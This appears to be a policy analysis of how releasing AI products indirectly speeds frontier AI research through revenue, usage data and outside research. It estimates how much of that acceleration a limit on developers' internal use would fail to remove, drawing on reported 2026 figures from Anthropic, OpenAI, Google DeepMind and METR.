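# How Public AI Products Indirectly Speed Up AI Progress

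## What public release adds to AI research, and what a limit on internal use covers

A company that has built an AI model can use it to speed up further AI research in two ways. It can use the model in-house to write code and run experiments for the next model. It can also release the model, which brings in revenue, provides user feedback on where the model does well and badly, and lets researchers elsewhere use it in their own experiments. Discussions of AI improving AI usually concern the in-house work, and some proposals for slowing that improvement would restrict only that work.

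The models discussed here are mostly large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, or weights. Training is the long computation that sets the weights, and inference is running the finished model. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Public release means making a model available outside its developer, whether as a product such as a chatbot, through a paid programming interface (API) that customers' software sends requests to, or as weights to download. An open-weight model is one that anyone may download and run. Internal use means a developer using its own models, released or not, for its own AI research and engineering.

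Researchers often start working with new models before the public can, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with staff of frontier companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it.

### The inputs of AI research

Research scientists at these companies form hypotheses, design experiments and try to explain odd results. Research engineers write the code for the experiments, keep them running, fix bugs and assemble datasets. The work also takes many computers, and the models need data to learn from. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this process as a network of inputs and outputs, and its inputs reduce to these four: scientists, engineers, computers and data.

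Research compute is the computing power used for experiments and for training new models. Most of it goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Other inputs include human researchers, training data and, most recently, AI research labour, the work that models do alongside people or in their place. Much of this labour comes from coding agents, which are models that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision.

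How much AI research labour a developer has depends on how good its models are and on how much inference compute, the computing power for running finished models, it can spare for them. Cunningham and colleagues write the effective number of AI researchers as

$$N = K\,C^{\gamma}$$

where $K$ is the inference compute that goes to research, $C$ is the capability of the model, and $\gamma$ sets how much a gain in capability counts against simply running more copies. Doubling $K$ doubles $N$. A better model raises $N$ without a single new chip.

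AI progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware. Effective compute accounts for both by multiplying physical computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Recursive improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Some writers use a stricter definition. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for a process that runs with no human intervention. Under the looser definition, the loop has already begun, since frontier companies use their best models to help build the next ones.

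In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in two steps: better models enlarge the effective AI research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better models. They estimate that once models do AI research at expert level, and cost about as much to run as today's models, one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

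But a bigger workforce still needs computing power and data. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) points out that AI assistance does not by itself give a company more of either. Each new idea also has to be tested with the same limited computing power. Chan and colleagues likewise list compute and data among the things that could hold the loop back. Public release can bring in more of both.

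### Direct and indirect loops

In a direct loop, the developer's model works on its own successor. In an indirect loop, the model's release brings in something that research needs, even if the model does no research for its developer.

```
DIRECT LOOP
developer's staff use the model   -> AI research labour     -> better model

INDIRECT LOOPS
customers pay for the model       -> research compute       -> better model
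users accept, edit, rate answers  -> training data          -> better model
outsiders do research with it     -> labour outside the firm -> better models
```

Revenue is the easiest channel to see. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." Cunningham and colleagues include the same loop in their model, where capability raises income, income pays for compute, and compute raises capability. They consider it self-evident that this already happens inside single companies. They also note that investors finance more of the labs' spending than current customers do. Sales probably still matter, though, because they affect how much a company is willing to build. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar listed user growth, enterprise commitments and revenue among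 the evidence behind the company's investment decisions.

Serving customers also uses computing power that could otherwise run experiments. The channel's net contribution is therefore the compute bought with revenue minus the compute used to serve customers.

Usage data are records of what users ask, accept, reject, edit and rate. Developers can train on them or use them to decide what to work on next. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, which makes new sources of data attractive. The value of usage data should vary a lot by subject, though. In mathematics and coding, a model can produce its own attempts and learn from automatic checks of whether they worked. Users' reactions ought to matter most where no such check exists, such as in judging an essay's quality.

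Outside research is the most indirect channel. Once a model is on sale, a start-up or a university can use it to run AI experiments. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes one example, a system that the company Intology built on Anthropic's released Claude Opus 5 to refine other models after their initial training. Release also permits distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. This outside work does not necessarily help the company that released the model. It speeds up progress at the frontier only if the outsiders reach the frontier themselves, or if their methods reach frontier developers through papers, shared code or hiring.

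The loops run at different speeds. A developer can use an improved model for research almost at once, but new hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues observe. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their numerical estimate partly because they expect them to be slower. These slower loops could still have a large effect. Compute bought with last year's customer revenue can run this year's in-house coding agents, so the revenue loop also strengthens the direct one.

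Stix and colleagues argue that companies may come to see selling access as less valuable than keeping their best models for their own research, and may then cut back on release. That would weaken the indirect loops. In Friar's account, however, wider adoption pays for each round of research, which gives companies a reason to keep releasing models. A company can also do both, selling one model while its staff work with the next.

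### What a limit on internal use covers

An internal-use limit is a rule or promise that restricts internal use for AI research and leaves public release open. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed a blunt version in June 2026, in a thread that Willison (2026) quoted: a company that says AI should slow down, and has the best model, should make sure its own organisation can't use it. (Howard himself opposes slowing down. He was asking for consistency.)

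Such a limit would cover more than AI systems doing a scientist's job. Toner and colleagues say developers use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers during training, jobs that once took human judgement. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. All of that is internal use, but other work is harder to classify. According to Friar, one of OpenAI's models helped to optimise the software that serves the company's customers. A rule-maker could call that product engineering, but more efficient serving frees computing power that the company can use for research.

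The definition covers only a developer's use of its own models, so a company under the limit could still buy access to a rival's released model and use it for research.

An internal-use limit would reverse the emphasis of much existing law. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reviewed American and European rules for frontier AI and found that they deal mainly with systems that outside users can reach. The California and New York laws do address internal use, but they leave key terms undefined. Kwon and Casper think this neglect is a mistake because internal use is "upstream" of release, meaning that what a company does with its models in private shapes what it sells later. That is true, but sales also shape research, because the revenue helps pay for it.

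Interest in such limits grew after employees of frontier companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and a later one had more than 1,300. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It also says that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

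The workers who signed the statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the aim as tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The statement does not specify a limit on internal use or release. That vagueness helped it gather support, including endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as companies, but it also drew complaints. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording but reprinted a line-by-line attack by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the statement understated the danger. Amodei wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that pacing does not mean halting model training.

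The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, was more definite in August. It said that if automated AI research crosses a threshold of serious risk, companies should have reasons to move computing power and staff away from the riskiest internal work. Those resources could go into research that makes further automation safer, or into running models for customers and building new applications. The second option comes close to a limit on internal use, but serving customers earns money that companies can spend on more computing power.

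### Leakage

Leakage is the part of the AI-driven acceleration that an internal-use limit fails to remove. Three rates of progress define it:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{g_1 - g_0}{g_2 - g_0}$$

Here $g_0$ is how fast the frontier would advance if developers neither released their models nor used them for research. Human researchers funded by investors would still make progress in that case. $g_1$ is the rate with release but no internal use, and $g_2$ is today's rate, with both. The rates can use any measure, such as yearly growth in effective compute, as long as it is the same for all three. The denominator is the total acceleration from release and internal use together, and the numerator is the acceleration from release alone.

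Suppose, for illustration, that $g_0$ is 1, $g_1$ is 1.3 and $g_2$ is 2. Leakage is then 0.3 divided by 1, or 30%. A perfectly enforced limit would cut the pace from 2 to 1.3, removing 70% of the acceleration. The limit would remove all of the acceleration if leakage were zero, and none of it if leakage were 100%. Leakage could also be negative, if serving customers took more computing power away from research than their payments bought.

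Release and internal use probably reinforce each other, because extra computing power is more useful to a company that has capable AI researchers to run on it. The formula counts this joint gain entirely as an effect of internal use. That is right for judging a limit on internal use, because the limit would remove the joint gain too. But it also means that the other 70% in the example is probably more than internal use would add without release.

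Leakage depends largely on what is holding research back. It is high if experiments are waiting for computers, because more AI labour then adds little while revenue adds a lot. If computers are plentiful and good researchers are scarce, the direct loop dominates and leakage is low. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed, and Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how far labour can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive. Leakage also depends on the period considered, since revenue can take years to become working data centres.

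Nobody has measured leakage directly. Only $g_2$ is a real-world rate, and the other two have to be estimated from a model or a comparison. The companies publish little that would help. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what developers spend on inference for research, and hardly any on spending on training data.

The closest thing to a measurement is an estimate that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made at Anthropic in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing AI research. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. The earlier pace somewhat resembles $g_1$, because Anthropic was already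 selling its models and at first had them write only a small share of its code. But its sales were also smaller then, and the comparison provides no way to work out $g_0$.

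## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: how much their own models speed up their research

A limit on internal use can remove only the acceleration that internal use causes, which is the direct loop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on their internal use in 2026. Most of these figures measure how much work the models do, and only a few measure how much faster the models are improving, which is what matters for leakage.

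### Code, tasks and spending

The largest numbers are for code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Anthropic's model Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to copy and paste, and it climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By the third quarter the multiple was above 45, according to an October securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The 90% refers to code contributions across the company. News reports have been inconsistent about Claude's share. After the June report, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put it at 80%, while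 The Decoder put it at over 90%.

Anthropic has also tried to measure contributions other than code. One experiment, which The Next Web describes, tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any mistakes they make about who was leading affect it.

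OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) put the median researcher's use of coding agents in mid-August at more than $600 a day, and use at the 90th percentile at over $7,000. The median had been $14 a day in late March, according to the investor Tunguz, so it rose more than fortyfold in under five months. These sums are what a customer would have paid for the same use, and the computing may have cost OpenAI much less. The "researchers" include people who manage projects or maintain the research organisation's computer systems.

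OpenAI also counted hours. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the humans. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns against reading this as 3.1 extra researchers per person, because the figure shows only how much work OpenAI hands to agents. A night an agent spends on failed attempts adds as many hours as a night it spends solving the problem.

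OpenAI also found that in January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments. Several teams that held help sessions for researchers saw attendance fall during the year, and one of them stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output. The agents also still needed a lot of steering. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention.

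### From activity to progress

Faster coding speeds up only the part of research that consists of coding. Suppose that coding takes up a share $p$ of the work and that AI makes it $s$ times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If coding takes half of a project's time, making it eight times as fast makes the whole project 1.8 times as fast. Making coding 45 times as fast raises that to just under 2, and no further improvement in coding can take it past 2. As coding gets faster, the other parts of the work, such as deciding what to try, take up a growing share of the time.

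Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used similar reasoning to estimate what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies about its researchers' productivity. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, the other work would limit how much code was useful, and engineers in the example above could not usefully write more than twice as much. Since they wrote eight times as much, they must now be using more code for each piece of research. Some of the extra code is probably useful, for instance because it lets people test ideas they would once have skipped. But one commenter on Kwa's post wrote that in product development, easier coding had let his team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

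By the same formula, if Claude instantly did the 26% of work it leads at Anthropic and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if some of the work Claude leads would not have been done without it.

Spending is an even less direct measure of progress, because it is an input to research. It can rise because agents have become more useful or easier to start, or because researchers have switched to a more expensive model. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, separated inputs such as agent use from outputs such as experiments and scores on a capability index. Of the outputs it listed, the index most directly reflects how good the models are.

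Experiments also require computing power, so a gain in researchers' productivity normally produces a smaller gain in progress. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had grown a lot since 2025, so the record cannot be attributed to agents alone. The company expects computing power to become a more important constraint as other constraints ease.

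OpenAI's experience that August shows how easily a company can move chips between jobs. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. A limit on internal use could have a similar effect, because it would free the inference compute that now runs coding agents, and a company could put much of that compute into experiments designed by people.

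### The pace at Anthropic

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is a closer measure of what a limit on internal use would affect, because METR looked at how good the models were. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

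The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Bot Mutiny reports that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain that gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

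Anthropic's own figures therefore differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on the measure:

| Measure at Anthropic | Compared with | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 | 2024 | over 45 |
| Code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 2024 | 8 |
| Employees' estimate of their own gain from AI | no AI help | 4 |
| Growth of the capability index since October 2025 | growth before then | 1.9 |

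The fourfold gain comes from a poll of 130 employees, and Anthropic believes the real gain is somewhat lower, according to the news site tokenfeed.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the measured acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, though METR thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence to protect information that could speed up other developers. The 80% figure is therefore an informed judgement that outsiders cannot check. It also concerns well-specified tasks, where progress may be faster than on messier work.

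Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

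Although 1.97 and 2 are nearly the same measurement, 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company will consider the threshold met when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its securities filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

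The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to estimate how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7. The calculation starts from METR's central guesses that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. It assumes that the effects of different causes multiply, which gives $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.74. Adding 80% of the extra pace would instead give 1.8.

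This estimate is a reading of METR's evidence, so it does not independently confirm that AI has sped up Anthropic's research. It surprised the forecasters, whose most aggressive model three months earlier had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues stress that making all progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. One of their forecasts assumes that the figure was only 1.2 in May. If that is right, the direct loop has strengthened quickly, and a limit on internal use would have removed much more acceleration in November than in May.

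### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

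Google's experience is a good reason not to judge the pace of progress by the share of code that AI writes. AI's company-wide share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. If the October finding is right, much of that rise happened without a clear change in the pace of research. The explanation for Argon's score also matters for a limit on internal use, because a company under such a limit could still buy more compute.

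Seven weeks after Argon's release, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that he credited it for better models and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran without people.

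The two accounts could both be true. The October report covered Argon, and AI may have contributed more to the later models. AI can also do a large share of the research without pushing the pace above its earlier trend, if progress would otherwise have slowed. But the company had an incentive to give each account when it did. A finding of no acceleration is convenient in a safety report, and in November the lab had a reputation to repair because the research firm SemiAnalysis had written in August that it was no longer a frontier lab, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it rests on an index tracked over time. Kavukcuoglu gave no comparable measurement, and the four releases in five weeks could just reflect Google's scheduling.

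Agents' limited skill at open-ended research may also be limiting the direct loop. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. This result suggests that people were still supplying many of the best ideas, though agents can speed up research considerably by carrying them out.

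### The range of plausible speed-ups

OpenAI said in its September report that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but did not quantify the overall effect. The range therefore depends mainly on Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its earlier level. If AI accounts for 80% of the change, and we again assume that the causes multiply, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4. The true range is somewhat wider because the 80% is uncertain. These figures also slightly understate AI's total effect because Anthropic's engineers already had some help from Claude in the earlier period.

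At the central estimate, Anthropic's pace would fall from 2 times its earlier level to about 1.15 times without AI's contribution. A limit on internal use might have slowed Google DeepMind very little in October. For late 2026, the evidence is consistent with a speed-up from internal use of anywhere between roughly 1 (no noticeable effect) and 2.4 times. The best estimate for Anthropic is about 1.7 times.

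## Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence: paying for compute with and without customers

Anthropic's accounts give an idea of how much a developer under an internal-use limit could still earn from customers and spend on chips. The company published them in October 2026, ahead of its initial public offering (IPO) of shares, and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is a useful comparison because it raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell.

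### From a customer's payment to a chip

Most of Anthropic's income comes from businesses that pay by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) puts these fees at about $13.1 billion of the $16.3 billion Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026.

Many of these payments pass through another company first. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer its Claude models to their customers. Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each of these companies.

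Much of the money then returns to the same three companies, because they also rent computing power to Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software that Anthropic built to spread its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The company has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for capacity that, in Anthropic's words, will "train and run Claude". Anthropic pools its income, rents chips and decides what each chip will do, so no particular payment is tied to a particular research chip.

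The share that goes to research matters most for leakage and is also the least certain number. Kahn reports that serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 and computing and infrastructure for research cost $9.7 billion, a total of $12.1 billion. But Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for the period was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so at least one of Kahn's figures must include something else. The $9.7 billion may include researchers' pay.

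If the $2.4 billion is right and consists entirely of compute, serving customers took 27% of the total. That leaves about $6.5 billion, or 73%, for research and everything else, which could include free users and the coding agents that Anthropic's own staff run. The split is plausible because it is nearly the same as OpenAI's in 2024, when Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and about $2 billion on running models for users. Neither set of figures separates experiments from final training runs.

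On these numbers, compute spending averaged $55 for every $100 of sales in the first half of 2026. About $15 of that served customers. The other $40 went to research and other uses, and only that part can speed up research.

### The quarterly accounts

Anthropic's quarterly compute expense follows from the half-year total and the growth rates that Strauss and O'Reilly give. Combined with the revenue in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, it gives the following picture, in billions of dollars:

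| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72 cents | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48 cents | +1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.8 | 58 cents | −0.6 |

A year earlier, Anthropic's revenue could not have covered its full compute bill. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Investors must therefore have covered at least 60% of the bill, even if all revenue went towards it. The figure fell to about $1.48 by the third quarter of 2025 and below a dollar in 2026.

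The third quarter of 2026 looks worse than the second because compute costs grew faster than sales. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic mainly blamed compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations with shares. Even so, the money left after paying for compute rose from about $6 billion to about $7.1 billion.

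Most of the much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months, is an accounting charge, so it is little help in working out who paid for the chips. Anthropic had borrowed from investors under notes that convert into shares, and the shares it owed them rose in value as the company did.

Cash flow is a better guide. Parekh reports that Anthropic's operations brought in a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using a net $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025. The 2026 surplus probably includes some interest on money from investors, since Anthropic earned $2.4 billion on its cash and investments in the first nine months of the year. Still, customers were by then covering nearly all of the company's running costs, including most of its research.

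The simpler of two ways sales can pay for research is for a company to sell access for more than it costs to provide and spend the margin on compute. Competition limits how much it can raise this way. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A price cut leaves less money for the developer's experiments unless it attracts enough extra use to make up the difference.

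### Borrowing against future sales

Expected sales can also fund research. If investors, lenders and suppliers expect a company's revenue to grow, they may provide money or chips now in return for a share of that revenue later.

Anthropic has raised far more this way than it has earned. Parekh puts its total fundraising at $141.1 billion, including $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Its revenue from the start of 2023 to June 2026 was about $21 billion. In November the IPO raised another $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A small part of that went to existing shareholders, who were offering about 3% of the shares according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company set its final price.

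The IPO shows how sales and investment reinforce each other. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors kept to that multiple, each extra dollar of yearly sales would add about $22 to the company's value. The shares sold in the IPO made up about 5% of the company and raised more than a year's revenue.

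But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic still had about $131 billion of its investors' $141 billion. If it had used only $10 billion of that money while taking in $21 billion from customers, customers had paid for roughly two thirds of its spending since 2023. This estimate is imprecise because revenue and cash receipts are not the same thing. The remaining money matters mostly because it lets the company make commitments.

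MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The company must pay $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. At the third-quarter rate, the first year's payments are slightly more than a year of revenue, and the total is about 13 years of revenue.

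Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. Kahn reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. The company acknowledged in its filing that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments.

Suppliers seem willing to take on some of the risk. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, along with $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Strauss and O'Reilly describe $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom. Leasing lets Anthropic use chips long before it finishes paying for them. Google and Amazon have their own reasons to help, because they own shares in Anthropic and sell its models.

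It is unclear how much of this money depends on sales. Revenue that grows fourteenfold in a year would persuade many investors on its own. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop" by having Claude improve its successors, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Some investors may therefore be paying for the research itself, in the hope that it leads to much larger sales. An internal-use limit could make them invest less even though it left every product on the market. In that case, the revenue channel would carry less leakage than today's fundraising suggests.

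### OpenAI's larger deficit

OpenAI relied on investors much more heavily in 2025. The writer Ed Zitron made its accounts for that year public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. Customers' payments therefore equaled 38% of its costs, compared with 96% for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026.

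Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute and a major shareholder. Those payments exceeded OpenAI's entire revenue, even though its sales were almost three times Anthropic's. A large customer base therefore does not guarantee a margin to spend on research. OpenAI's sales that year supported research more by making investors willing to cover its losses than by providing such a margin.

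The two companies' accounts cover different periods, and Anthropic also ran at a loss in 2025. The difference may reflect how fast the industry is changing more than the companies themselves. Either way, profits alone don't show most of the effect that releasing products has on research.

### Research without customers

Safe Superintelligence planned to have no customers until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. Reuters reported in September 2024 that the company, which had about ten employees, had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion and planned to spend the money on computing power and staff. By April 2025 it had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Google's parent company Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia were among the investors. Google also agreed that month to supply it with chips, though the companies did not say how many.

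Sutskever defended the arrangement in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion and that its gap in research compute with larger companies was smaller than it looked. He said companies with products spend much of their money running models for users, need engineers and sales staff to support those products, and divide their research among many product features.

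He has a point about the totals, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that the remaining gap is very wide. If $2.4 billion of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, the other $6.5 billion was more than twice everything Safe Superintelligence had raised by the time of the interview. A small company can still make an important discovery with much less compute, particularly if its ideas don't need huge training runs to test, but it can't run nearly as many experiments.

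Safe Superintelligence's fundraising shows that a developer can go without sales for a few years if investors believe that sales, or something equally valuable, will come. It does not show that funding for research would continue if nobody could ever sell an AI model. The company's investors presumably expect a return, and the most obvious source of one is a future product. Sutskever told Patel that the company might release something sooner than it had planned.

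Anthropic also once relied on investors to fund research that customers could not yet pay for. It raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022, but did not release Claude until March 2023. Its revenue in that first year of sales was only $41 million.

Google could instead fund AI research with advertising revenue. It bought DeepMind in 2014, and for years the lab's revenue came from other Alphabet companies. DeepMind's accounts show that it lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. Alphabet could easily afford this. In 2024, it made $100 billion in profit, and advertising brought in about $265 billion of its $350 billion revenue. Google DeepMind has credited compute for part of its recent progress, and a company with Alphabet's profits can buy a great deal of compute even if no customer pays for a chatbot.

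Google's advertisers are customers too, but they were paying for space beside search results long before language models existed. Their money therefore belongs in $g_0$, the pace without release or internal use, and release adds proportionally less to Google's research budget than to Anthropic's. The two sources of income are becoming harder to separate as Google puts AI models into its search engine, since some advertising income now depends on a released model.

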